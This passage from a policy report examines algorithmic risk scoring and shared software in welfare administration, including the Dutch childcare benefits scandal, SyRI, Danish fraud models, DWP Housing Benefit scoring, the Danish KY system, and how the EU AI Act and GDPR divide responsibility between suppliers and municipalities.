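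A score without reasons also changes the investigator's task. If she knows that the declared rent differs from the landlord's figure, she can ask about the rent, and the resident can settle the matter with one document. If she knows only that the score is high, she has to check everything, so no single document can clear the resident. In a file with dozens of requirements she will probably find a problem, which then seems to confirm the score. The resident gets a demand for documents that doesn't mention what is in doubt, and if the resident sends the wrong ones, the incomplete reply becomes a new reason for suspicion. This can happen even if the investigator doesn't particularly trust the software.

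### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known example of suspicion turning into accusation. The Tax Administration's benefits office paid parents, selected them for checks and investigated them itself, while municipalities had only a marginal role.

The childcare benefit, which dates from 2005, covered up to 96% of childcare costs for families on low incomes. Parents received it in advance, and the tax office calculated the exact entitlement afterwards. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the social affairs ministry wrote the conditions and managed the budget, while the tax office belonged to the finance ministry. The Council of State, which advises on bills and also contains the country's highest administrative court for such cases, had recommended a hardship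 clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, essentially because the office had to process benefits mechanically and exceptions would get in the way, and parliament passed the act without the clause. Until 2011 the office's IT was so poor that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The gang had not claimed childcare benefit, but the fraud drive that followed covered all the benefits. The finance ministry gave the benefits office €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. The office's managers worked on that basis until 2019. A ministerial committee led by Prime Minister Mark Rutte called for a hard line on fraud by every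 possible method. Parliament unanimously passed a stricter fraud act within about six months, although the Council of State had warned that the speed would make careful scrutiny difficult.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), drawing largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how the tax office's "risk classification model" worked from 2013. Developers had built the model from examples of correct and incorrect past applications, and it used several dozen risk factors. Each factor an application met added points to its score. The office automatically approved applications with low scores, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model was self-learning, so new examples could change it without a programmer deciding on the change.

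One factor was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship, and those without it received higher scores. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak, because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality even if it treats all foreigners alike.

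The officials who reviewed the selected applications did not know why an application had scored high. According to Amnesty International, the office suspended payments as soon as the model selected a parent and then asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The opaque model only partly explains this lack of answers, because an official who rejected a contract for a missing signature knew the reason and could have told the parent.

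#### Suspicion without a score

Many parents came under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the model. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find childcare agencies and other intermediaries that organised fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before anyone had checked their individual cases. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" problem, meaning that 80% of such a group would be in the wrong and 20% would not, though nobody had figures to support this ratio. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the benefits office kept treating parents as suspects after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

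Officials also searched their databases by nationality. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Another project, which the social affairs ministry launched in late 2013, did involve local government. Municipal health services inspected the quality of childminding agencies, while the tax office stopped benefits for parents whose records contained errors. The aim was to cut off bad agencies' income. The proposal noted that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets, so its drafters could foresee that many parents would fail the check because of an agency's paperwork. It still called them "parents committing fraud".

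#### All or nothing

A failed check was so destructive because the office took an "all or nothing" approach. If a parent had missed part of the compulsory personal contribution, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. In one case a parent owed €11,891 for childcare in 2013 and could prove payment of €11,775.56. The office set the year's benefit at zero because of the missing €115.44. Parents on the lowest incomes had received the most, so they usually had to repay the most.

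The office normally collected the debt in 24 monthly instalments, so a parent who owed €12,000 had to pay €500 a month. Parents who could not afford that could request a personal repayment plan, but the office rejected about two-thirds of requests because it decided that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence. Amnesty International found that the office had applied this label by default to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000. If they didn't pay, the office could seize their cars and force the sale of their homes.

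None of the statutes explicitly required the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. He replied that the office could also grant a lower amount and should assess each case on its merits, though he considered the strict reading "arguable". The office chose the strict reading and asked the courts to confirm it.

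#### The courts until October 2019

The Council of State supported the tax office for eight years. In August 2011, in a case about housing benefit, it held that the law gave the office no power to waive or reduce a repayment demand. It then applied this rule to childcare benefit. In 2013 it rejected a mother's argument that repayment had caused her serious financial hardship. In 2014 a parent relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the court answered that an advance payment was not property. It stated its position most fully in June 2016, when it held that neither the costs a parent could prove she had paid nor her personal circumstances could reduce the debt. Some lower courts had tried a more proportionate interpretation, and the Council of State overruled them.

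The tax office and the court reinforced each other. In late 2012 the responsible junior minister, Frans Weekers, wanted the parents in one large case to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full recovery that December, his officials told him he had no other legal option left, and he gave in. Yet the office had asked the court for this strict reading. At a hearing before the 2016 judgment, it also opposed a tolerance threshold that would let parents keep the benefit if they had paid, for example, 95% of the costs. It argued that any percentage would be arbitrary and might encourage parents to underpay.

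The Council of State began to change its position in April 2019, when it rejected the claim over the missing €115.44. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned its earlier approach. It now interpreted the Childcare Act as allowing the office to award benefit for the costs a parent had actually paid, and required the office to avoid disproportionate consequences. Parents had spent years losing cases that they could have won under this interpretation. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had not given them the protection they were entitled to expect from the highest administrative court.

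#### How long parliament took to find out

Officials and ministers had plenty of warning. In August 2013, social affairs officials described full repayment as a very severe penalty for parents whose agencies had wrongly advertised free childcare. In late 2014, the tax office proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry did not want to change the law, so the proposal was dropped, and each ministry could hold the other responsible.

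In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 families in the CAF 11 case. A few weeks later the government assured parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. Eric Wiebes, the junior minister who signed that answer, later called it idiotic. An official had written a memo in March 2017 that admitted mistakes and argued for compensation, but nobody had shown it to Wiebes. His successor, Menno Snel, treated the case as an isolated one until 2019. Parliament set up its inquiry in July 2020, the inquiry reported in December, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch state has been dealing with compensation ever since.

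Parliament depended on ministers for information, which was often late, incomplete or wrong. A few members kept asking questions, but many others had spent years demanding tougher action against fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry, criticises members of parliament for passing poor laws and then failing to fix them.

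### How much of the harm came from the model

The model influenced which parents officials investigated. A high score alone led officials to suspend a parent's payment and demand documents, which is serious for a family that has to pay for childcare every month. But the debts of tens of thousands of euros came from the all-or-nothing approach, and many of these debts led to years of poverty because officials refused repayment plans.

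Without the model, the office would still have ruined parents it found through tips, suspected agencies or random checks, though fewer of them might have been foreign nationals. With the model but without the all-or-nothing approach, the parent who was €115.44 short would have faced a small correction. Parents without Dutch citizenship would still have faced more checks and longer waits than Dutch parents with similar files, which is discrimination even if they end up repaying nothing.

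Neither early account can be used to measure how much of the harm the model caused. Amnesty International focuses on the model but says it doesn't attribute all the harm to it, and the 2020 inquiry excluded risk profiles and blacklists from its remit. There is therefore no reliable published count of parents who fell into debt because of a high score, and popular claims that an algorithm ruined thousands of families go beyond the evidence. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes one speaker at the later inquiry's hearings who rejected the idea outright, saying "They were not automated decisions".

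The 2024 inquiry gives the more convincing explanation. It held the cabinet, parliament, the implementing agencies and the courts jointly responsible, and it blamed the use of data, budget cuts and the rule that fraud control had to pay for itself. It also found that authorities had made the damage worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores with one another. This matters for municipalities because an official who receives a score from another authority is even less able to judge it than the officials in the tax office were.

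Dutch legal scholars disagree about how far the legislation was to blame. Some argue that a law without a hardship clause was bound to produce such results. Others reply that the law always left room for proportionate decisions, as the court eventually recognised. The history of the rulings supports the second group's interpretation of the law, but a hardship clause would have made the office's strict reading much harder to defend in 2009, and officials who doubted that reading could have cited the clause.

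The Dutch House of Representatives warned in 2024 that "it could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns had not changed. It recommended a right to personal contact with the authorities, easier access to legal aid and a larger budget for the data protection authority. The cabinet at the time left the substantive response to its successor, which responded in December 2024, according to the Dutch government's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024).

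### SyRI: national scoring of neighbourhoods

SyRI (System Risk Indication) divided the work between levels of government. Dutch municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and other authorities could form a partnership and ask the social affairs minister to analyse an area, often a poor neighbourhood. A data bureau combined their records under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. The social affairs inspectorate then reviewed the matches and sent risk reports on named residents to the partners, who could open investigations.

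The District Court of The Hague stopped the use of SyRI on 5 February 2020, after a lawsuit by civil rights organisations. It ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that authorities could use new technology for it, but they found that the legislation made SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The state had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not establish how the system worked or whether it disadvantaged poorer residents and those with a migration background. It considered such disadvantage a real risk because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

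A municipality in a SyRI partnership could request an analysis and act on the result, but its investigators, like the judges, could not examine the model because the state kept it secret. Residents knew even less. The minister announced each project in the official gazette, but nobody had to tell a resident about a risk report on her. A false alarm intruded on her privacy and could lead to an investigation, and she could not contest a report she had never heard of. If an investigation led to a decision, she could appeal to the authority that issued it, which would probably not be the authority that had scored her.

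The state did not appeal the judgment, and SyRI ended. Municipalities could still select residents with their own models, as Rotterdam and Amsterdam did. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a separate act that lets certain partnerships of public bodies, some of them with municipal members, combine and analyse personal data. Critics called the bill "Super SyRI". The act mainly covers organised crime, financial crime and complex problems of care and safety, so it does not simply restore SyRI, but it raises the same question of who may inspect the analysis.

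### Denmark: a national agency selects and municipalities investigate

Since 2012, the agency Udbetaling Danmark has taken over the payment of most Danish pensions, family benefits and housing support from municipalities. The pension body ATP administers the agency. Municipalities still decide on other benefits, such as social assistance, and have control units that interview residents and collect evidence. The agency's data unit combines public registers, selects cases that look suspicious and passes many of them to these units. Unlike the Copenhagen rehabilitation model, this register matching has an explicit legal basis, in the act on Udbetaling Danmark.

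In a November 2024 report on the agency, Amnesty counted up to 60 models for detecting fraud. One of them, "Really Single", estimates whether a person who receives benefits as a single parent or single pensioner lives with a partner. Another checks for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that such models penalise unusual households and people with a migration background, and that the system probably amounts to "social scoring", which the EU AI Act has prohibited since February 2025.

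The agency and ATP rejected the claim of social scoring and maintained that citizenship, which some of the models use, is not sensitive personal data. That may be correct under data protection law, where nationality is not one of the special categories, but it does not address the objection about discrimination. The Dutch model also used citizenship rather than ethnicity, and the Dutch data protection authority still found it discriminatory.

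Amnesty could not test the models for unequal treatment because the agency gave it only partly redacted documents, refused full access to the code and data, and declined a joint audit. The claim of unequal treatment therefore rests on the design of the models and on interviews with residents, not on error rates for different groups. This evidence is enough to justify an independent test, but it does not prove how large the effect is. The agency has the data to run such a test or let someone else run it, so the missing evidence counts more against the agency than against Amnesty.

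A caseworker in a municipal control unit can question a resident about her household, but the caseworker did not choose the model's criteria and cannot change them. If the model flags a resident wrongly, she may have to explain who sleeps in her home and why, and the municipality pays for the staff time. A resident who loses a benefit can appeal to the national appeals board, Ankestyrelsen. A resident who is cleared has no decision to appeal, and the authorities may never discover that the model selects people like her too often.

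### Britain: Housing Benefit and the wrong estimate

The British scheme has the best published figures. Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes with their rent. Local councils decide claims and pay the benefit under rules set by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national welfare ministry. Councils send DWP regular extracts from their claims, which DWP uses to score every claim. Under *A9/2020* (2020), a DWP circular to councils, every council began to receive a monthly file in autumn 2020 that ranked each claim from high to low, whether or not the council took part in the review scheme. DWP marked the 400,000 highest-scoring cases in the country and divided them among the councils. Staff at participating councils then carry out a "full case review", in which claimants have to confirm their circumstances.

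The score estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, which is fairer than estimating whether she is a fraudster. Runnymede Borough Council, in south-east England, says on its website that it reviews the cases with the highest DWP risk scores. Test Valley Borough Council tells residents in *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* that selection does not imply suspicion, but that it will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month. A pensioner who spends five weeks in hospital could therefore lose her rent support because of a false alarm.

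#### Two in three became one in three

In a pilot that DWP ran before launching the model, two out of three high-risk cases had the wrong amount of benefit. In *A5/2020* (2020), DWP called the model "a good predictor" of changed circumstances and told councils that reviewing high-risk cases would give them the greatest return on investment. After three years of real use, only one in three high-risk cases had the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by the British privacy organisation Big Brother Watch, which obtained the figures from DWP.

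The AI Incident Database's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) records a Guardian report that more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated. According to Big Brother Watch, the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million. That is roughly £22 per person, which seems low because it excludes the time and worry of the people under review.

A model with a hit rate of one in three may still be useful. If only one claim in ten was wrong, as in the invented city above, its hit rate would be more than three times that of random selection. Judging the model would require the share of wrong payments in a random sample of claims from the same period. The figures show that DWP's forecast was far too optimistic, and it took an outside organisation to make this public. The hit rate may have fallen since the pilot because, for example, early reviews corrected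 the worst cases or the pilot covered unusual councils.

The model also uses personal characteristics, including age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy (The Canary, 2024). These may well predict changes in a household, since children grow up and leave home, but using them also means that some groups face more reviews than others. Big Brother Watch also found that councils' own algorithms had assigned fraud scores to 540,000 people before they could receive Housing Benefit or help with council tax.

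DWP could see how the model worked, while councils received its output. The claimant deals with the council, which writes to her, can suspend her payment and defends its decision if she appeals. An appeal tribunal can correct the amount of her benefit, but the choice to review her claim is not a decision about her entitlement. DWP answers to Parliament for the model but has no direct duty to explain it to her.

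#### When the estimate becomes a target

DWP also uses a risk estimate to measure councils. According to DWP's *A8/2025* (2025), its "indicator" compares the benefit reductions a council has made with the reductions DWP expects, which depend on the estimated risk that claims have changed. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* explains that DWP divides the reductions achieved by the expected figure. If DWP expects reductions of £10,000 a week and a council finds £5,000, the council scores 0.5. The score would be the same whether its staff had worked badly or the estimate had been twice too high, as the forecast from the pilot was.

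The indicator also counts only reductions. A caseworker who finds that a widow has been underpaid for a year makes the payment more accurate but does not improve the council's ratio. The Dutch tax office had a much cruder incentive, since it had to recoup €25 million a year, and British councils do not reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature. Still, both arrangements reward officials for finding money to take back and make it awkward to report that most suspects were innocent.

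A DWP division of about 140 staff monitors councils' speed, accuracy and fraud detection, and offers "support and challenge" to those that miss expectations, according to the department's *LA Welfare Direct 4/2026* (2026). A council can pay a benefit claim that the model ranks as high risk, but its performance figures may suffer if it does so often.

#### What remains in 2026

DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025 lite* (2025) prepared councils for the scheme's seventh year, and a circular has since extended the scheme to March 2027. The 2025 document refers to councils that "elect" to use the monthly risk file, so councils can choose their cases in other ways. Full case reviews remain mandatory for councils in the scheme. For this financial year, DWP has asked Test Valley to review only claimants of pension age.

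Councils are losing responsibility for most of the younger claimants. DWP's *Housing Benefit adjudication circulars 2026* (2026) includes a June circular on the closure of working-age Housing Benefit. Universal Credit replaces it for most of these people. DWP runs Universal Credit itself, so a single ministry selects, investigates and decides the cases. A claimant then has only one authority to ask for an explanation, but no council caseworker looks at the file before DWP acts on its own suspicion.

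## Shared software, national guidance and the duties of each level

A municipality can keep the right to decide a case but have little influence on how the rule reaches its caseworkers. Several bodies interpret parliament's wording before a draft appears on a caseworker's screen, and the resident sees almost none of their work.

### From the statute to the setting

Software cannot search a register for a "lasting" impairment, so in the shower case someone had to decide which documents count as evidence and how old they may be. The ministry recommended hospital records but did not rule out other proof. The company's agent checks only hospital records.

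| Link | In the shower case | Who can change it | Who learns of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A right to necessary changes after a lasting impairment | Parliament | Everyone, through publication |
| Guidance | "Lasting" means a year, and hospital records are good proof | Ministry | Municipalities, and the company if it follows the guidance |
| Supplier's reading | Search hospital records only | Company, sometimes at the joint buyer's request | Possibly only the company's developers |
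| Setting | How old a document may be before the agent ignores it | Company for everyone, the municipality within limits the company sets | Municipal system administrators |
| Local practice | Ten minutes per draft | Municipal managers | Caseworkers |

The supplier's interpretation of the guidance is the easiest step to overlook because it looks like a technical matter. A developer's choice of registers may appear only in a specification that no lawyer reads. A municipality that notices the gap can ask for a change, but the company may answer that its other customers are satisfied. If the ministry rewrites its guidance, the old interpretation stays in the software until somebody orders and pays for an update.

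### How the 225-hour rule went wrong in Denmark

A Danish case documents nearly every link between shared software, national guidance and the duties of each level. The software, KY (Kommunernes Ydelsessystem, the municipalities' benefits system), ran on fixed rules and had no AI agent. KOMBIT, the municipalities' joint IT company, commissioned it from Netcompany, and every Danish municipality uses it. Folketingets Ombudsmand (the parliamentary ombudsman) gives the fullest short account in *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023).

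Under the 225-hour rule, municipalities reduced social assistance for people who had received it for at least a year within three years and had not done 225 hours of ordinary work in the past 12 months. People whose ability to work was too limited for an ordinary job were exempt. The municipal job centre recorded the exemption, and the municipal benefits office decided on the payment.

STAR, the state's labour market agency, required job centres to enter an end date for every exemption. In some cases they entered one without considering whether the person should lose money from that day. The KY system then used the date to send the person an automatic letter that announced a reduction and invited comments. If the person did not reply and nobody corrected the date, the benefits office could cut the payment of someone who was legally exempt. The safeguard depended on replies from people the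 municipality had already found unfit for ordinary work. According to DKNYT's *Kommunalt it-system fratager automatisk borgere kontanthjælp*, the municipality of Randers traced the problem in its own cases to staff who had registered exemptions but had not extended them, so the system acted on the original date.

At the end of 2020, STAR found examples in most municipalities and asked all municipalities to investigate. By May 2022 the municipalities expected to repay about 19 million kroner in just over 5,700 cases, or roughly 3,300 kroner per case. KY probably did not cause all of these cases, because municipalities were still switching to it until November 2021. All the cases involved the end-date requirement, which STAR did not suspend until June 2022.

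KY also had a worse fault. It assigned a caseworker to issue a decision, but in some cases it cut the payment before anyone had sent one, so some residents lost money without a decision they could appeal.

KOMBIT (2023) wrote to all municipalities on 17 January that a user test in 2019, before KY went into operation, had shown that the software did not handle the rule correctly. KOMBIT redesigned the process with several municipalities, but found in spring 2022, after the special pandemic exemptions had ended, that it was still inadequate. It asked STAR how to interpret the law and received an oral answer at meetings before Christmas. It wanted a written answer before changing the software and was still waiting for one in mid-January. Meanwhile, municipalities had to follow a manual workaround because nobody could switch off the automation.

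That month STAR told KL that the design could be unlawful and asked how it would be corrected. The minister informed parliament's employment committee that STAR had reminded municipalities that they were responsible for lawful administration and software. The municipalities were legally responsible because they made the decisions, but none of them could rewrite KY, turn off the function or settle what the rule meant. They could only make sure that caseworkers caught every task in time. The ombudsman found the number of wrongful reductions worrying and saw serious questions about whether KY had gone into use too early. He closed the inquiry in June 2023 because the authorities were already correcting the faults.

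### Why a shared fault looks like noise

A wrong setting in a shared system produces the same mistake in every office, so comparing offices does not reveal it. Caseworkers' mistakes differ between offices. One caseworker misreads medical letters, another forgets to ask about income, and a manager who compares offices can see that one office refuses applications unusually often.

Suppose 98 municipalities each handle 500 home-adaptation cases a year with the agent from the shower case. Caseworkers get 8% of cases wrong for various reasons. In a further 2%, the decision is wrong because the agent never queried the physiotherapist's register. All these figures are invented.

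| | One municipality | All 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 500 | 49,000 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 40 | 3,920 |
| Usual random variation (one standard deviation) | about 6 | about 60 |
| Extra mistakes from the shared fault | 10 | 980 |

An increase from 40 mistakes to 50 in one office could be due to chance, which often moves the number by six or more. Nationally, the extra 980 mistakes are about 16 times the usual variation. Mistakes caused by a fault in shared software grow in proportion to the number of cases, while random variation grows only with its square root.

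An office does not know that it made 50 mistakes. If it rechecks 25 closed files a year, there is a 60% chance that none of them contains the shared fault and a 31% chance that exactly one does. A single faulty file looks like an oversight by the caseworker. But the 2,450 files that all the offices recheck would contain about 49 with the fault, which should be enough for someone reading them together to find the cause.

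The Danish figures fit this pattern. STAR later compared national data on married people and found 234 who had lost money although they appeared to be exempt. They lived in 73 municipalities, on average about three in each. Local audits for 2021 had included the 225-hour rule as a separate item, and according to the ombudsman, none of the audit reports STAR received mentioned uncorrected errors. The audit firm BDO, which the minister had asked to examine the rule specifically, reported 11 significant types of error in 2023.

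Once somebody has identified a fault in shared software, the affected cases are easier to find because it affects them in the same way. KOMBIT could order a list from Netcompany of everyone whose payment KY had reduced, whereas a municipality has to look for its caseworkers' individual mistakes file by file. An AI agent makes such a list harder to produce. It may query the physiotherapist's register for one resident and skip it for the next, so the company can only find the affected cases if the system has recorded each search.

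### The AI Act: provider and deployer

The EU AI Act would probably not have protected the people who lost money through KY, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act does cover the agent in the shower case. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Help for a woman who cannot wash at home very likely falls into this category, though a free bus pass is more doubtful.

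A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The company assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, and has to document the assessment and register the system. In the shower case, the company might argue that the agent only prepares the caseworker's assessment, but that would be a weak argument because the agent drafted the refusal and left out the document that should have changed the outcome. A municipality should ask to see the company's written assessment before buying.

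If the agent is high-risk, the company is its provider, meaning the body that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks, test the system, document how it works, write instructions and correct faults. For benefit decisions, the provider also checks its own compliance, and no outside body approves the system before it is sold.

The municipality is the deployer, the body that uses the system. Under Article 26 it must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell residents that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A municipality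 with software like KY could hardly suspend use, because it could not turn off the faulty function without disrupting other payments.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The municipality must describe how and how often it will use the agent, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could face, who oversees the agent and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For similar uses, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one from the provider. This saves the 98 municipalities from writing the same document, but if the original assessment overlooks something, such as physiotherapy notes, every copy will have the same gap.

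#### When the municipality becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a municipality takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A municipality that builds its own agent for benefit decisions is the provider from the start.

Suppose the municipality finds the gap in the search and wants to add the physiotherapist's register. If the company designed the agent so that customers could add registers, the municipality remains a deployer. If the municipality's own programmer changes the search in a way the company had not planned for, the change may count as substantial, and the municipality would have to test and document the agent as a manufacturer would. The rule is reasonable, since a company cannot be responsible for changes it doesn't control, but it discourages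 the municipality from fixing a fault it has found.

A municipality can more easily become a provider by accident when it changes a system's purpose. If it buys a general writing assistant and an employee writes a standard instruction that makes the assistant judge whether an impairment is lasting, the municipality may have become the provider of a high-risk system without formally deciding to build one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, now requires the original provider in such cases to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many suppliers of general assistants have good reason to specify this.

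#### The postponed dates

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date applies to the role changes in Article 25 and the duties in Articles 26 and 27.

Systems already in use by that date have even longer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. Whether a system qualifies depends on when the company first put that type and model on the market. If the company sold its agent to one municipality in November 2027, another could start using the same design in 2029 and benefit from the same grace period. A company that knew its agent's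 search was too narrow would then have a reason not to redesign it. Suppliers often replace the models behind their agents, and a new model might count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle this.

Under provisions already in force, municipalities must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended wording no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The provisions also allow them to process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias in a system. They do not have to look for bias, and they may not pass that data to other parties. With 500 cases each, they would need to combine at least their results to see a pattern like the one in the invented example.

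### Controllers and joint controllers

The GDPR applies now, and the AI Act leaves it almost entirely intact. The GDPR assigns responsibility to the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Bodies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They have to agree openly on who does what, and a resident can exercise her rights against any of them.

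Influence over settings can be enough for joint control. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU court held that the operator of a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for the statistics on the page's visitors, partly because the operator had chosen the criteria used to produce them. This was so even though the operator saw only anonymous figures. The court added that joint responsibility does not have to be equal.

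The municipality in the shower case is the controller because it uses the resident's data to decide her application. The company would normally be its processor. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, a processor may decide technical matters, but essential choices, including which data to process, are reserved for the controller. When the company decides that the agent reads hospital records and never physiotherapy notes, it is choosing which data to process. A data protection authority could treat the company as a controller for that choice, or it could blame the municipality for letting its processor make it.

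| Body in the shower case | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Provider | Processor, but controller if it makes essential choices itself |
| Municipality | Deployer, or provider after certain changes | Controller |
| Joint buyer | No role if it only negotiates, provider if the agent carries its name | Processor or joint controller, depending on what it decides |
| Ministry that wrote the guidance | No role | Usually no role |
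| Register agencies | No role | Controllers of their own registers |

The two laws differ most on who is responsible for the search. The choice of registers is part of the product under the AI Act, so the company must test and correct it, but it is also part of the municipality's processing under the GDPR, so the municipality must answer for it. A municipality that adds a register acts as a controller should under the GDPR, but it may become a provider under the AI Act. An oversight plan that follows only one of the laws will therefore miss one body's responsibility for the search. It is safest for the company to document the search and for the municipality to approve it.

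Neither law covers the ministry, although its guidance led the company to search only hospital records. Similarly, in the KY case, STAR had required the end date, but the municipalities had to reopen the cases and repay the money. National law can name the controller for a particular task, so a parliament could make a ministry share the controller's responsibility whenever the ministry dictates which data a system must contain.

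### Central supply or local choice

Danish municipalities had good reasons to buy KY together. Albertslund Kommune's *KOMBIT Monopolbrudsprojekter*, a page for municipal staff, presents it as part of a joint effort to end the company KMD's monopoly on three core systems and to get better and cheaper IT. Few municipalities could develop such a system or test a supplier's claims on their own. Public bodies in the United States face a similar problem. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites a US senator's statement that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, and reports that experts expect a higher share in state and local government, which has less expertise of its own.

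Equal treatment is another serious argument for shared software. Two people with the same injury should not get different answers because they live in different municipalities. But shared software can ensure this only for the steps it controls. Once KY needed a workaround, the outcome again depended on how quickly each benefits office handled its tasks.

Being able to fix a fault in one place is less of an advantage in practice than it sounds. KOMBIT knew of trouble with the 225-hour rule in 2019 and was still waiting for a written interpretation in January 2023. It controlled the software, STAR interpreted the law and the municipalities carried the legal responsibility, so none of them could fix the fault alone. Central supply offers this advantage only if somebody must answer legal questions in writing by a deadline.

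Supporters of local choice can point to Esbjerg, one of the first municipalities to use KY. At a meeting on 15 January 2021, it warned that moving more municipalities to the system then would be irresponsible. It repeated its concern in a letter to KOMBIT's project director when ten more were about to switch, according to Esbjerg Kommune's *Kommunernes Ydelsessystem*. It cited the considerable extra work for caseworkers. The rollout continued, and the last municipalities joined that November. KOMBIT had already acknowledged that several municipalities had probably not been fully prepared for its shared sickness-benefit system, which all of them had been using since June 2020. It had also acknowledged that its own help and KL's had apparently been insufficient.

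Esbjerg knew more than the project's managers about how KY affected daily casework, but it had no power to stop the system. Letting each municipality choose its own software would have given Esbjerg that power, and would also have left each one to find the faults in its own system. Randers could explain its own errors but could not see how many there were nationally. Small municipalities might have had to buy from whichever large supplier would sell to them.

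Central supply makes more sense for the parts of an agent that depend on the same law everywhere, such as the list of registers it searches. Each municipality should decide how much of its casework to give the agent, and needs to be able to switch it off without waiting for the others. Keeping that option costs money, because the office must still have people who can do the work.

### Contracts for agents

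Guidance on AI agents for local government began to appear in 2026, mostly in the United States. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* aims to help state and local agencies use agents responsibly, including deciding where human review remains essential. It covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability. Levinson (2026), in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*, reported its release in September. NASCIO, the association of state IT chiefs, reports in *Beyond Generation* (2026) that 88% of US states have responsible-use policies or similar safeguards for AI, and 84% keep track of where they use it. Such policies bind the government's own staff, but suppliers have to follow only the law and their contracts.

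General advice on buying AI is more specific about suppliers. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* include one on evaluating and contracting for AI products. The Federation of American Scientists argues that some of the most important decisions about public-sector AI are made in contracts, yet agencies may not ask about bias tests, access to training data or how a model reaches its decisions. The City of San José, in California, offers other agencies a template, the AI FactSheet, on which suppliers state a system's essential technical details during procurement.

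A factsheet describes the product on the day of purchase. An agent's behaviour depends on the registers it can reach, the model it runs on and the company's instructions to it, and the company can change all of these after the sale. A contract for an agent therefore needs duties that last as long as the agent is in use. The amended AI Act's list for new providers is a good starting point. A municipality can demand the same documentation, information on known failure modes and test access even when the law does not require them. The Act will also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies the model inside it. The municipality is not a party to that agreement, so it should ask what the agreement covers.

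The KY case suggests further contract terms. The municipality should be able to turn off each automatic function separately. The company should give notice before it changes what the agent searches, supply a list of affected cases within days of discovering a fault, and correct unlawful functions without first negotiating a price. In the shower case, the contract would also have to list the registers the agent does not search, so that the municipality could see the gap before the resident applied. A small municipality negotiating alone is unlikely to get all of this from a large supplier, but 98 municipalities negotiating together might.

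## What an AI agent does in a case file, and how it fails

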